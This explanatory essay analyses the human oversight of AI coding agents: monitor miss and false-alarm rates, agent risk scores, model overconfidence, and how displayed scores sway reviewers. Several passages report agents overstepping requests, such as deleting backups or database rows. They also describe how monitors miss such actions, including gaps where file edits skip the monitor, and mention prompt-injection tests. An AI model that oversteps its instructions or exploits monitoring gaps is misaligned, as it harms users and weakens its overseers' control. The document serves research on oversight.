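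A more basic problem is that Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, then they refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as ordinary ones. That would mean they could partly tell the two apart but were strongly inclined to approve. If they refused 13.6% of ordinary prompts, the same rate as for dangerous commands, they could not tell the two apart at all. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same criticism of vigilance research, where a detection rate alone doesn't show how willing people are to respond.

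Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both its monitor's false-alarm rate and its miss rate, which depend heavily on how readily the monitor blocks. The monitor has a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking. Alone, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. With both stages, the monitor wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Someone who saw only the miss rates would conclude that the second stage had made the monitor worse.

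The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, but the 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The same mistake could easily happen with the backup script, because the developer did ask the agent to clean up the repository. The commands in the tester study may have been easier for the monitor to catch, because the experimenters inserted them and the tester's requests would not have seemed to authorise them.

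Outside tests give mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to attack the monitor with synthetic examples, and improvements during that work cut the monitor's miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, found that auto mode had a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits never reached the monitor.

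Independent replies are especially useful here because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded on his blog the next day. He accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He did not repeat the tester study, but he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, mainly those on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the monitor's effect, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when the models ran without it.

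### Harm in ordinary use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

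These people were working on real projects, so one objection to the tester study does not apply here. But they chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their systems were riskier. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose that six of 1,000 manual sessions and six of 1,000 auto-mode sessions involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though manual approval was no more dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

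Apart from matters of taste, users may approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans because plans contain more to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The gap could therefore arise even if people read prompts and plans with the same care.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that remained.

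### An experiment with both rates

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured what the Anthropic study left out. In one part of the experiment, 34 people who did not work in software approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants stopped 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, a false alarm rate of about 6%, so they could tell many of the bad actions from the good ones. Of the seven bad actions, one looked harmless, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Excluding that action, they stopped about 68%.

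The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% could have several causes besides the rarity of bad actions, which made up 39% of the prompts in Yan's experiment and a tiny share in Anthropic's. Yan's participants also read descriptions in plain language, and their sessions took only about 11 minutes. The kind of bad action may matter too, since an action that oversteps a request is not the same as a dangerous command.

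Yan's other groups provide some evidence on whether fewer prompts would help. For 44 people, a model automatically approved eight safe actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven bad ones. These people stopped 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than those who saw everything, although 70% of their prompts concerned bad actions. Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the bad actions that reached them, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. This comparison is imperfect because some of these participants joined after random assignment had ended, and their own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, neither group showed any sign of being more careful with fewer prompts.

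## How a trust score is made and what it leaves out

A security team overseeing hundreds of agents can't answer every approval prompt, so its members are more likely to start from a list that rates each agent or alert with a number, grade or colour. Producing that rating takes several steps, each of which discards information a reviewer might want. The rating can still help people decide what to read first, even if the number is badly wrong.

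### From events to a colour

At least two Microsoft products rate the risk of AI agents. Entra ID Protection monitors how agents sign in and what they try to access, and Purview Insider Risk Management monitors what they do with a company's data.

A trust score is based on events, such as an agent signing in or opening a file, and can only include those that some sensor records. Microsoft's security dashboard draws on Defender, Entra and Purview, so if a company hasn't deployed one of these products, the dashboard lacks that product's data. Microsoft says the dashboard flags missing capabilities. Without such a warning, an unmonitored agent could look the same as one that has done nothing wrong.

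Software then turns events into signals. As Microsoft describes it, Entra ID Protection learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a spike in sign-ins or an attempt to reach an unfamiliar resource. It also flags failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, sign-ins on behalf of a risky user, activity that resembles known attacks, and agents that an administrator has confirmed as compromised. If the coding agent deleted the backup script while working in its usual repository with its usual credentials, that would not match any of these six detections. But an agent with a legitimate new job might well trigger one. All six run offline, so the rating can lag behind what the agent is doing.

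The next step is to weigh the signals. Companies can add agents to a Purview risk policy the same way they add employees, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*. For human users, Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* lists what determines an alert's risk score: the type, number and frequency of activities, the user's history, and anything that makes the activity more serious. A formula that combines these factors can give one serious act the same score as a string of minor ones.

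Microsoft planned an April 2026 release of indicators and a risk score designed for agents. In May, under an event notice by Emily_Perina (2026), Nathalia Borges of Microsoft explained that Purview compares an agent's activity with indicators and a baseline, combines the results into a score and assigns a risk level. A customer then asked what the indicators were and whether any documentation listed them. Without knowing the indicators, a reviewer can't tell whether a low score means that the agent behaved well or that the policy didn't cover what it did.

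The product then assigns the total to a band. In Microsoft's *Understand and configure risk levels in Adaptive Protection*, high severity covers scores from 67 to 100, so a 67 gets the same label as a 100 and a different one from a 66. Palo Alto Networks' *User Risk Scoring* counts 61 to 80 as medium and 81 to 90 as high. A score of 70 is high in Microsoft's product and medium in Palo Alto's, so it means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. Both scales are for human users, and the two companies calculate their scores differently, so neither is wrong.

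When a dashboard shows only the band, often as a colour, the viewer can't see the reasons behind it. Entra's automatic access rules for agents can't use those reasons either, because the risk level is the only condition they accept, according to Microsoft. A company can block every high-risk agent, but it can't use these rules to treat a burst of sign-ins differently from a confirmed compromise. The band also doesn't show how reliable the underlying detection is. For user accounts, Microsoft warns that its detection of unusual sign-in tokens is more likely than normal to produce false positives at the low and medium levels.

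A rating can also improve without any change in behaviour. In Adaptive Protection, a user's risk level resets after seven days by default, or when someone dismisses the associated alert. Purview lets an investigator dismiss up to 400 alerts at once.

Finally, people may misunderstand what the risk level measures. For user accounts, Microsoft defines it as how confident the company is that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials. This measures likelihood and leaves out how much damage the account could do. If a rating for agents works the same way, a medium-risk agent that can delete the customer database may deserve attention before a high-risk agent that can only read non-sensitive files.

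### Averages and worst findings

Suppose a dashboard rates an agent from 0 to 100 on five components. It scores 95 for authentication, 98 for data handling, 97 for logging, 96 for reliability and 20 for destructive actions. The average is

(95 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 20) / 5 = 81.2

If green starts at 80, this agent is green, and so is an agent that scores 81 on everything. This agent would stay green even if its score for destructive actions fell to 14. Adding five more components on which it averages 96.5 would raise its total to almost 89 without making it any less likely to destroy something.

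Changing the weights can fix this example, but the colour then depends on rather arbitrary choices. With equal weights, destructive actions count for 20% of the total. Raising that to 22%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, lowers the total to 79.7, so the agent is no longer green. It would be hard to justify choosing one weight over the other.

Averaging makes sense when the components are noisy measurements of the same thing, because the errors partly cancel. It makes less sense when strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another. For example, reviewers can use excellent logs to find out who deleted a database, but not to restore it.

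A rating system can let one severe finding set the grade instead of averaging all the findings. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment*, which documents a product that rates agents by their configuration, states the rule as "Combinations escalate; scores do not sum." A single condition, such as publishing an agent without authentication, is enough for a High rating. Lakera also looks for capabilities that are acceptable separately but dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential data, take in untrusted content and send information outside the company could leak that data after a prompt injection. Lakera can rate this combination Critical, even though three moderate scores would average to moderate.

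Under a worst-finding rule, one mistaken finding is also enough to set the grade. If each of five components has an independent 5% chance of wrongly appearing severe, about 23% of good agents will get a bad grade (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). The rule can also put too many agents in the same band. Lakera counts enabled code execution as a High condition, so most coding agents would presumably start there, and the grade would barely distinguish them. Since the assessment covers only configuration, it would not reflect that an agent had just deleted something.

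Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested how much the choice of formula matters in *AgentRiskBOM*. They scored 13 open-source agents from 0 to 100 on six inputs, including how autonomously the agent acts, the riskiest tool it can use and how sensitive its data is. Seven of the agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, yet only one scored high enough for the High band. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same label only 46% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who sees only the label, because the labels depended more on the formula than the ranking did.

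### Calibrated scores

The 81.2 in the example isn't a probability. Other scores do look like probabilities, and we can ask whether they are calibrated, meaning that cases marked 90% turn out right nine times in ten. A calibrated score is much more useful, because a reviewer can weigh a real probability of error against the effort of checking.

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for one kind of task. Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 actions a 95% chance of being right.

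| | Actions marked 95% | Actually right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Renaming files** | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| **Deleting files** | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| **All actions** | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall figure is perfect, so an audit that pooled all the actions would find nothing wrong. But if the agent's next job involves only deletions, 41% of the actions marked 95% will be mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often this kind of problem arises when AI models judge other models' answers. They used eight small judge models and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. For each judge, they fitted a correction to its confidence on one kind of task, then applied it to another. One standard correction method made the scores worse in 34% of 448 such transfers. Fitting the same method to just 16 labelled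 examples from the new task reduced that to 12%. A simpler method made scores worse in 13% of transfers, and in 9% when fitted to the new examples. Most of these judges were far weaker than the models companies use now, but the first method also made scores worse on average for the one larger model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some labelled examples from the new task are needed unless one is willing to make assumptions about it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks in which every case looks the same, but a quarter of the answers are right in one task and three quarters in the other. Someone without labels can't tell which task they have, so they must give both the same score, and any score will be at least 25 percentage points off in at least one of them.

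### Models' stated confidence

An easy way to get a score is to ask an AI model how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that a coding agent's finished patches for 100 difficult programming tasks were correct. Each model assessed patches from an agent built on the same model.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Chance of scoring a good patch above a bad one |
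|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 Codex** | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen successful patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing would give 50%. All three models were far too confident, and their scores were little help in finding the failed patches.

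Calibrating a score does not improve how it ranks patches. A standard statistical correction cut the average gap between GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence and its results from 42 percentage points to about 1, but this kind of correction leaves the patches in the same order. A monitor that gave every patch a 35% chance of success would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing which patch to read.

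Asking models to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of failed patches that got a score of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

AI judges often report high confidence in nearly all their assessments. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o mostly reported 90% to 100% confidence, but their accuracy was well below that. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three newer models judge 1,602 attempts by agents at real scientific requests. The judges reported confidence below 70% in only 72 of their 4,806 assessments, yet they disagreed on 560 attempts (35%) about whether the scientist would be fully satisfied. Someone who checked only the low-confidence assessments would see at most 72 attempts and miss most of the disagreements. No human graded the attempts, so we don't know which judges were right.

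Some models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and computed their Brier scores, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), but five models did worse than the guesser would. A model can also improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone.

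The overconfidence returned with a more recent model and harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it could probably solve. On the 87 valid problems, it gave itself a 62% chance on average and solved nine (10%). Its Brier score was worse than if it had given every problem a 50% chance.

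It was much better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them than at estimating that chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, but only 5 of the other 70 (7%). With nine successes in total, the size of that difference is very uncertain. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found a similar pattern in football forecasts. Accuracy rose from 50% in the lowest-confidence group to 73% in the highest, though the stated confidence was not a calibrated probability.

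A trust score may also fail to rank results usefully, as the coding patches show. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a data analysis would give a more positive conclusion if it were repeated with slightly different but reasonable choices. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual results (0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they didn't).

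Researchers can sometimes get a better score from a model's internal activity than from its stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe, a small predictor trained on that activity, was close to calibrated where the model's stated confidence was too high. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' success more accurately from internal activity than from visible output. But they used small open models, and customers of closed models usually can't see the internal activity.

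### Nine real alarms among 209

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (red)** | 9 | 200 | 209 |
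| **Not flagged (green)** | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flags, about 4%, are real. A reviewer who opens 20 flags at random has a 40% chance of finding no real problems. After a few days, the reviewer may reasonably conclude that red usually means a false alarm.

Reviewers learn the same lesson faster from green actions. Only one of the 9,791 unflagged actions is harmful, so a reviewer who opens 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of finding nothing harmful. The reviewer learns that green actions are safe, which is almost always true, and will probably not be checking when the harmful one appears.

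Checking a flagged action is more worthwhile than checking an unflagged one, although the reviewer's experience is the same whichever colour they check. If a check takes one minute and always finds the harm, it is worthwhile for a flagged action when the harm would mean more than about 23 minutes of lost time, and for an unflagged action only when it would mean more than 163 hours. Even losing the backups, which the earlier calculation put at 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours), would barely justify checking an unflagged action.

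Reducing false alarms makes a red flag more likely to be real. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reported for Claude Code's monitor, there would be about 40 false flags instead of 200, and 18% of flags would be real. The share of flags that are real also depends on how common harmful actions are. In a test where half the actions are harmful, 98% of the original monitor's flags would be real. A buyer who sees such a test could easily expect far fewer false alarms than the product will produce in use.

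### The case for ranking

People who defend scores can point to the same table. At two minutes each, reading all 10,000 actions would take one person 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. Reading the 209 flagged actions takes seven hours and covers nine of the ten harmful ones. A reviewer who spent those seven hours on randomly chosen actions would see 0.2 harmful actions on average. So even though 96% of the monitor's alarms are false, it lets the reviewer see 43 times as many harmful actions in the same time, provided that the reviewer reads the alarms.

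This argument holds even if the score is poorly calibrated. A reviewer with seven hours only needs the harmful actions to be near the top of the list, so a score like the one in the mathematics experiment could be valuable even though its probabilities were far too optimistic. Dutta and Moharir likewise recommend their score for setting priorities and noticing changes, and reject its use as an automated certificate.

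The labels should describe priority rather than safety. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes an AI triage tool that sorts alerts into "Needs attention", "Less urgent" and "Not categorized". "Less urgent" is a weaker claim than a green tick. "Not categorized" is useful too, because it keeps alerts that the tool couldn't evaluate from being mistaken for low-risk ones.

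Defenders can also argue that sending people more actions may make oversight worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request reduces. An AI model and a set of rules scored 125 possible actions by a coding agent, and Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. Sending the riskiest 64% of actions to this reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending everything let through 57%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and no people took part. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so the 64% figure doesn't show what share people should review in ordinary work.

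The same experiment shows how much triage depends on the quality of the ranking. Turan had chosen mostly hard cases, and the scores ranked these so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant sending nearly every safe one to the reviewer too. It also wasn't settled which actions were dangerous. When Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles, it called 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role. A company that ranks actions by risk has to decide whose idea of risk to use, and the colour a reviewer sees doesn't show which one it chose.

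## How a displayed score changes a reviewer's judgement

Suppose a developer sees an agent's request to delete the backup script and puts the chance of a mistake at 40%. The dashboard then shows the monitor's estimate of 10%, and the developer settles on 25%. If the developer investigates only when the chance is above 30%, seeing the score has prevented a check, even though the developer moved only halfway towards it.

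In experiments, people have followed wrong scores and overridden right ones. A score is most useful if people follow it when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. Whether they do so seems to depend largely on what else they can see and how much they already know.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, such as a number on a screen. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Researchers often measure how far a piece of advice moves someone by calculating the weight of advice:

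weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the developer, the weight is (25 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it completely, and negative for someone who moves away from it. The formula doesn't work if the initial estimate equals the advice. It also requires an initial estimate, so researchers have to ask for one before they show the score.

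A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If a person and a monitor make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the monitor a weight of

h² / (h² + m²)

where h is the typical size of the person's errors and m is the typical size of the monitor's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the monitor's errors are half as large as the person's, it is 0.8. So a weight of 0.5 is too low for an excellent monitor and too high for a poor one, and you can't tell from the weight alone whether a score has misled someone.

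People generally use advice less than they should. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved their judgements about 30% of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which general practitioners moved theirs about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with help from a working AI system, which showed its own estimate, the cells it had detected and some explanatory examples. About half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

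The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Laboratories use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. The average error could still fall because many improvements don't affect any decision. For example, moving from 60% to 50% brings an estimate closer to a true value of 45% but leaves it on the same side of the threshold.

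The 38 wrong switches are about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard reported for older medical systems. This figure probably understates how persuasive the AI was when it was wrong, because the 560 estimates include many where it was right. However, nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI. An expert who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any help, so the AI may not have caused all 38 switches.

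Rosbach and colleagues modelled the experts' final estimates as a weighted combination of the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44, and the expert's own earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it, which suggests that hurried experts anchored more on the AI's estimate. The AI's weights may be somewhat too high, because an expert's second estimate would tend to be close to the AI's even if the expert hadn't seen it, as both estimate the same true value.

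Wrong switches were no more common with the time limit (19) than without it (19). The wrong answers were further from the truth with the limit (28 percentage points on average, compared with 19), but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less. Seeing the AI's estimate raised the experts' average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, and they relied on the AI more in the cases where they felt most confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 out of 7). Whether the advice was correct made less difference to their confidence (5.8 for correct advice, 5.7 for incorrect). Some of the confidence a reviewer feels after seeing a score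 may therefore come from the score itself.

### Ten ways to show a fact-check

The pathologists saw all of the AI's output at once, so we can't tell from their results which part of the display influenced them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the parts in a large fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity*.

The researchers' AI checked single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. It searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

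The AI judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. Those are the sentences one would want to send to people, so the researchers used them to test how the AI could help.

They compared ten separate groups, with about 72 raters in each:

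- One group worked without the AI.
- One saw the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- One saw two reports by the AI that argued for opposite verdicts.
- Six saw various combinations of the AI's verdict, its confidence, and its reasoning together with the evidence.

Everyone could also do research online, and the researchers warned those who had the AI's help that the AI could be wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the groups.

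| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| **Search results and evidence** | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| **Evidence, reasoning and verdict** | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Raters who saw only the search results and evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which is clear over-reliance. Search results alone made little difference. The two opposing reports also made little difference, possibly because they contained so much text that people ignored them.

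Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without its reasoning. The verdict alone did not significantly reduce their accuracy in cases where the AI was wrong. This is only weak evidence that the confidence figure causes over-reliance, because the result for the verdict with confidence was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042) and at least one other display narrowly missed significance. Adding the confidence figure to the evidence, reasoning and verdict also did not increase over-reliance.

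The confidence figure clearly failed to protect raters. For these 280 sentences it was never above 62%, on a scale where 50% means that the AI's runs split evenly between the two verdicts. Such a low figure amounted to a warning that the verdict was little better than a coin toss, but raters still followed the verdict too often.

The evidence-only display looks best in this table partly because the AI was wrong so often. If the accuracy figures in the first two columns stayed the same, raters would give more correct answers overall with the reasoning and verdict than with the evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would get about 84% of answers right with the reasoning and verdict, compared with 79% with the evidence alone. But they would catch only 45% of the AI's mistakes instead of 64%. A company that chose a display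 by overall accuracy could therefore choose the one that lets more mistakes through.

In another part of the study, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, so carelessness or a lack of incentive can't fully explain their over-reliance on the AI.

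Practice made a larger difference. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at fact-checking, and those without help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly. The search results and evidence no longer helped. The fullest display, which included the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An interface that helps new reviewers may therefore stop helping the same people a few months later, or even make them less accurate.

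This was a study of fact-checking, not agent review. The raters judged one sentence at a time, could often look up the answer and had nothing of their own at stake. An agent's reviewer may have to work out what a command will do in combination with twenty earlier ones, and can't look that up online.

Evidence can also mislead. In the repository example, a display modelled on the best one in this study might list every file that mentions the backup script and leave out the agent's opinion that the script is unused. That would help if another program in the repository called the script. But the schedule that runs it every night is on a server, so the list would be empty and would look like good evidence that nobody needs the script.

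### People who override scores

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much harder to mislead. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rated each case from 1 to 20 for risk. It also labelled some of the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated. The county later discovered a fault that had fed wrong data into the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

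The workers investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were evidently noticing real differences, because when they investigated, the family needed services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

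The workers took some account of the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They also investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken label, which is still a large share, although we can't know how many of those they would have investigated anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still hear the call and read the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The fault corrupted the score's input data, but the records on the workers' screens were correct. Someone who sees only an agent's score and the agent's summary of its own work has no comparable way to notice that the score is wrong. A developer who learned the job by approving whatever the monitor marked green would also lack the workers'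 experience.

Overriding scores helps only if the overridden scores are wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies which found that judges vary widely in how far they follow risk scores for defendants. In one study, judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In another, human errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges were free to correct errors in either direction, but they tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations and were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

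People can also discount a good score. Rosbach and colleagues describe the pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. They would presumably have done better by copying it. Each extra point of initial confidence went with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with the participant's own answer.

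Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that a confident score can be less persuasive than a less confident one. They had 373 people read accounts of events such as car accidents and judge whether each was true. Participants also saw ratings from a fictitious AI lie detector. Both the ratings and the participants' answers used a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). The more confidently an account was rated a lie, the further people's answers were from the AI's rating.

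"Reject" is a strong word for this, because someone who answers −20 when the AI shows −45 still agrees that the account is a lie. People who avoid the ends of a scale will also always be furthest from extreme ratings. But that can't fully explain the gap between people's answers and the AI's, because the gap grew with the AI's confidence only when it called an account a lie, not when it called one true.

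Participants who saw ratings from the more accurate of two versions of the AI would also have judged better by following them. Those ratings placed a true account above a false one about 90% of the time, while the participants did so only 76% of the time. Loconte and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own ability to detect lies departed further from the AI's ratings. The researchers also suggest that people assume honesty by default and avoid accusing someone because of the social consequences. Reviewers may feel less reluctant to accuse an agent, although stopping it could still mean telling a colleague that their project has gone wrong.

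Perhaps people mainly resist scores when they already have a firm view, and follow them when they don't. This would fit the hotline workers, the more experienced pathologists and the participants who were sure of their answers. It would also fit the fact-checkers, who worked on sentences chosen for their difficulty. If so, a developer who knows a repository well is more likely to dismiss a correct warning, while a manager with hundreds of unfamiliar agents is more likely to accept a wrong green label. No experiment described here tests that prediction on agents.

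### Numbers, labels and warnings

A dashboard can show the same estimate as "85%", as "high confidence" or as a green dot. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared several such formats in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others came with sources alone, sources plus confident or doubtful wording, or none of these.

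The format made little difference. People trusted answers with a confidence label slightly more than answers with a percentage, by 0.13 standard deviations, but perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between any two formats. Making the label more prominent did not help either. These differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

More surprisingly, whether the indicator was high or low also made little difference. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and answers marked as low confidence at 3.62. An indicator that barely changes people's opinions can do little to mislead or warn them. However, Warren and colleagues asked for impressions of a single answer, and people who had to act on hundreds of scores might behave differently.

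The researchers' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the small effects. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. That last interpretation would be the most dangerous for a reviewer of agents, who would mistake a prediction for a record of a check that may never have happened.

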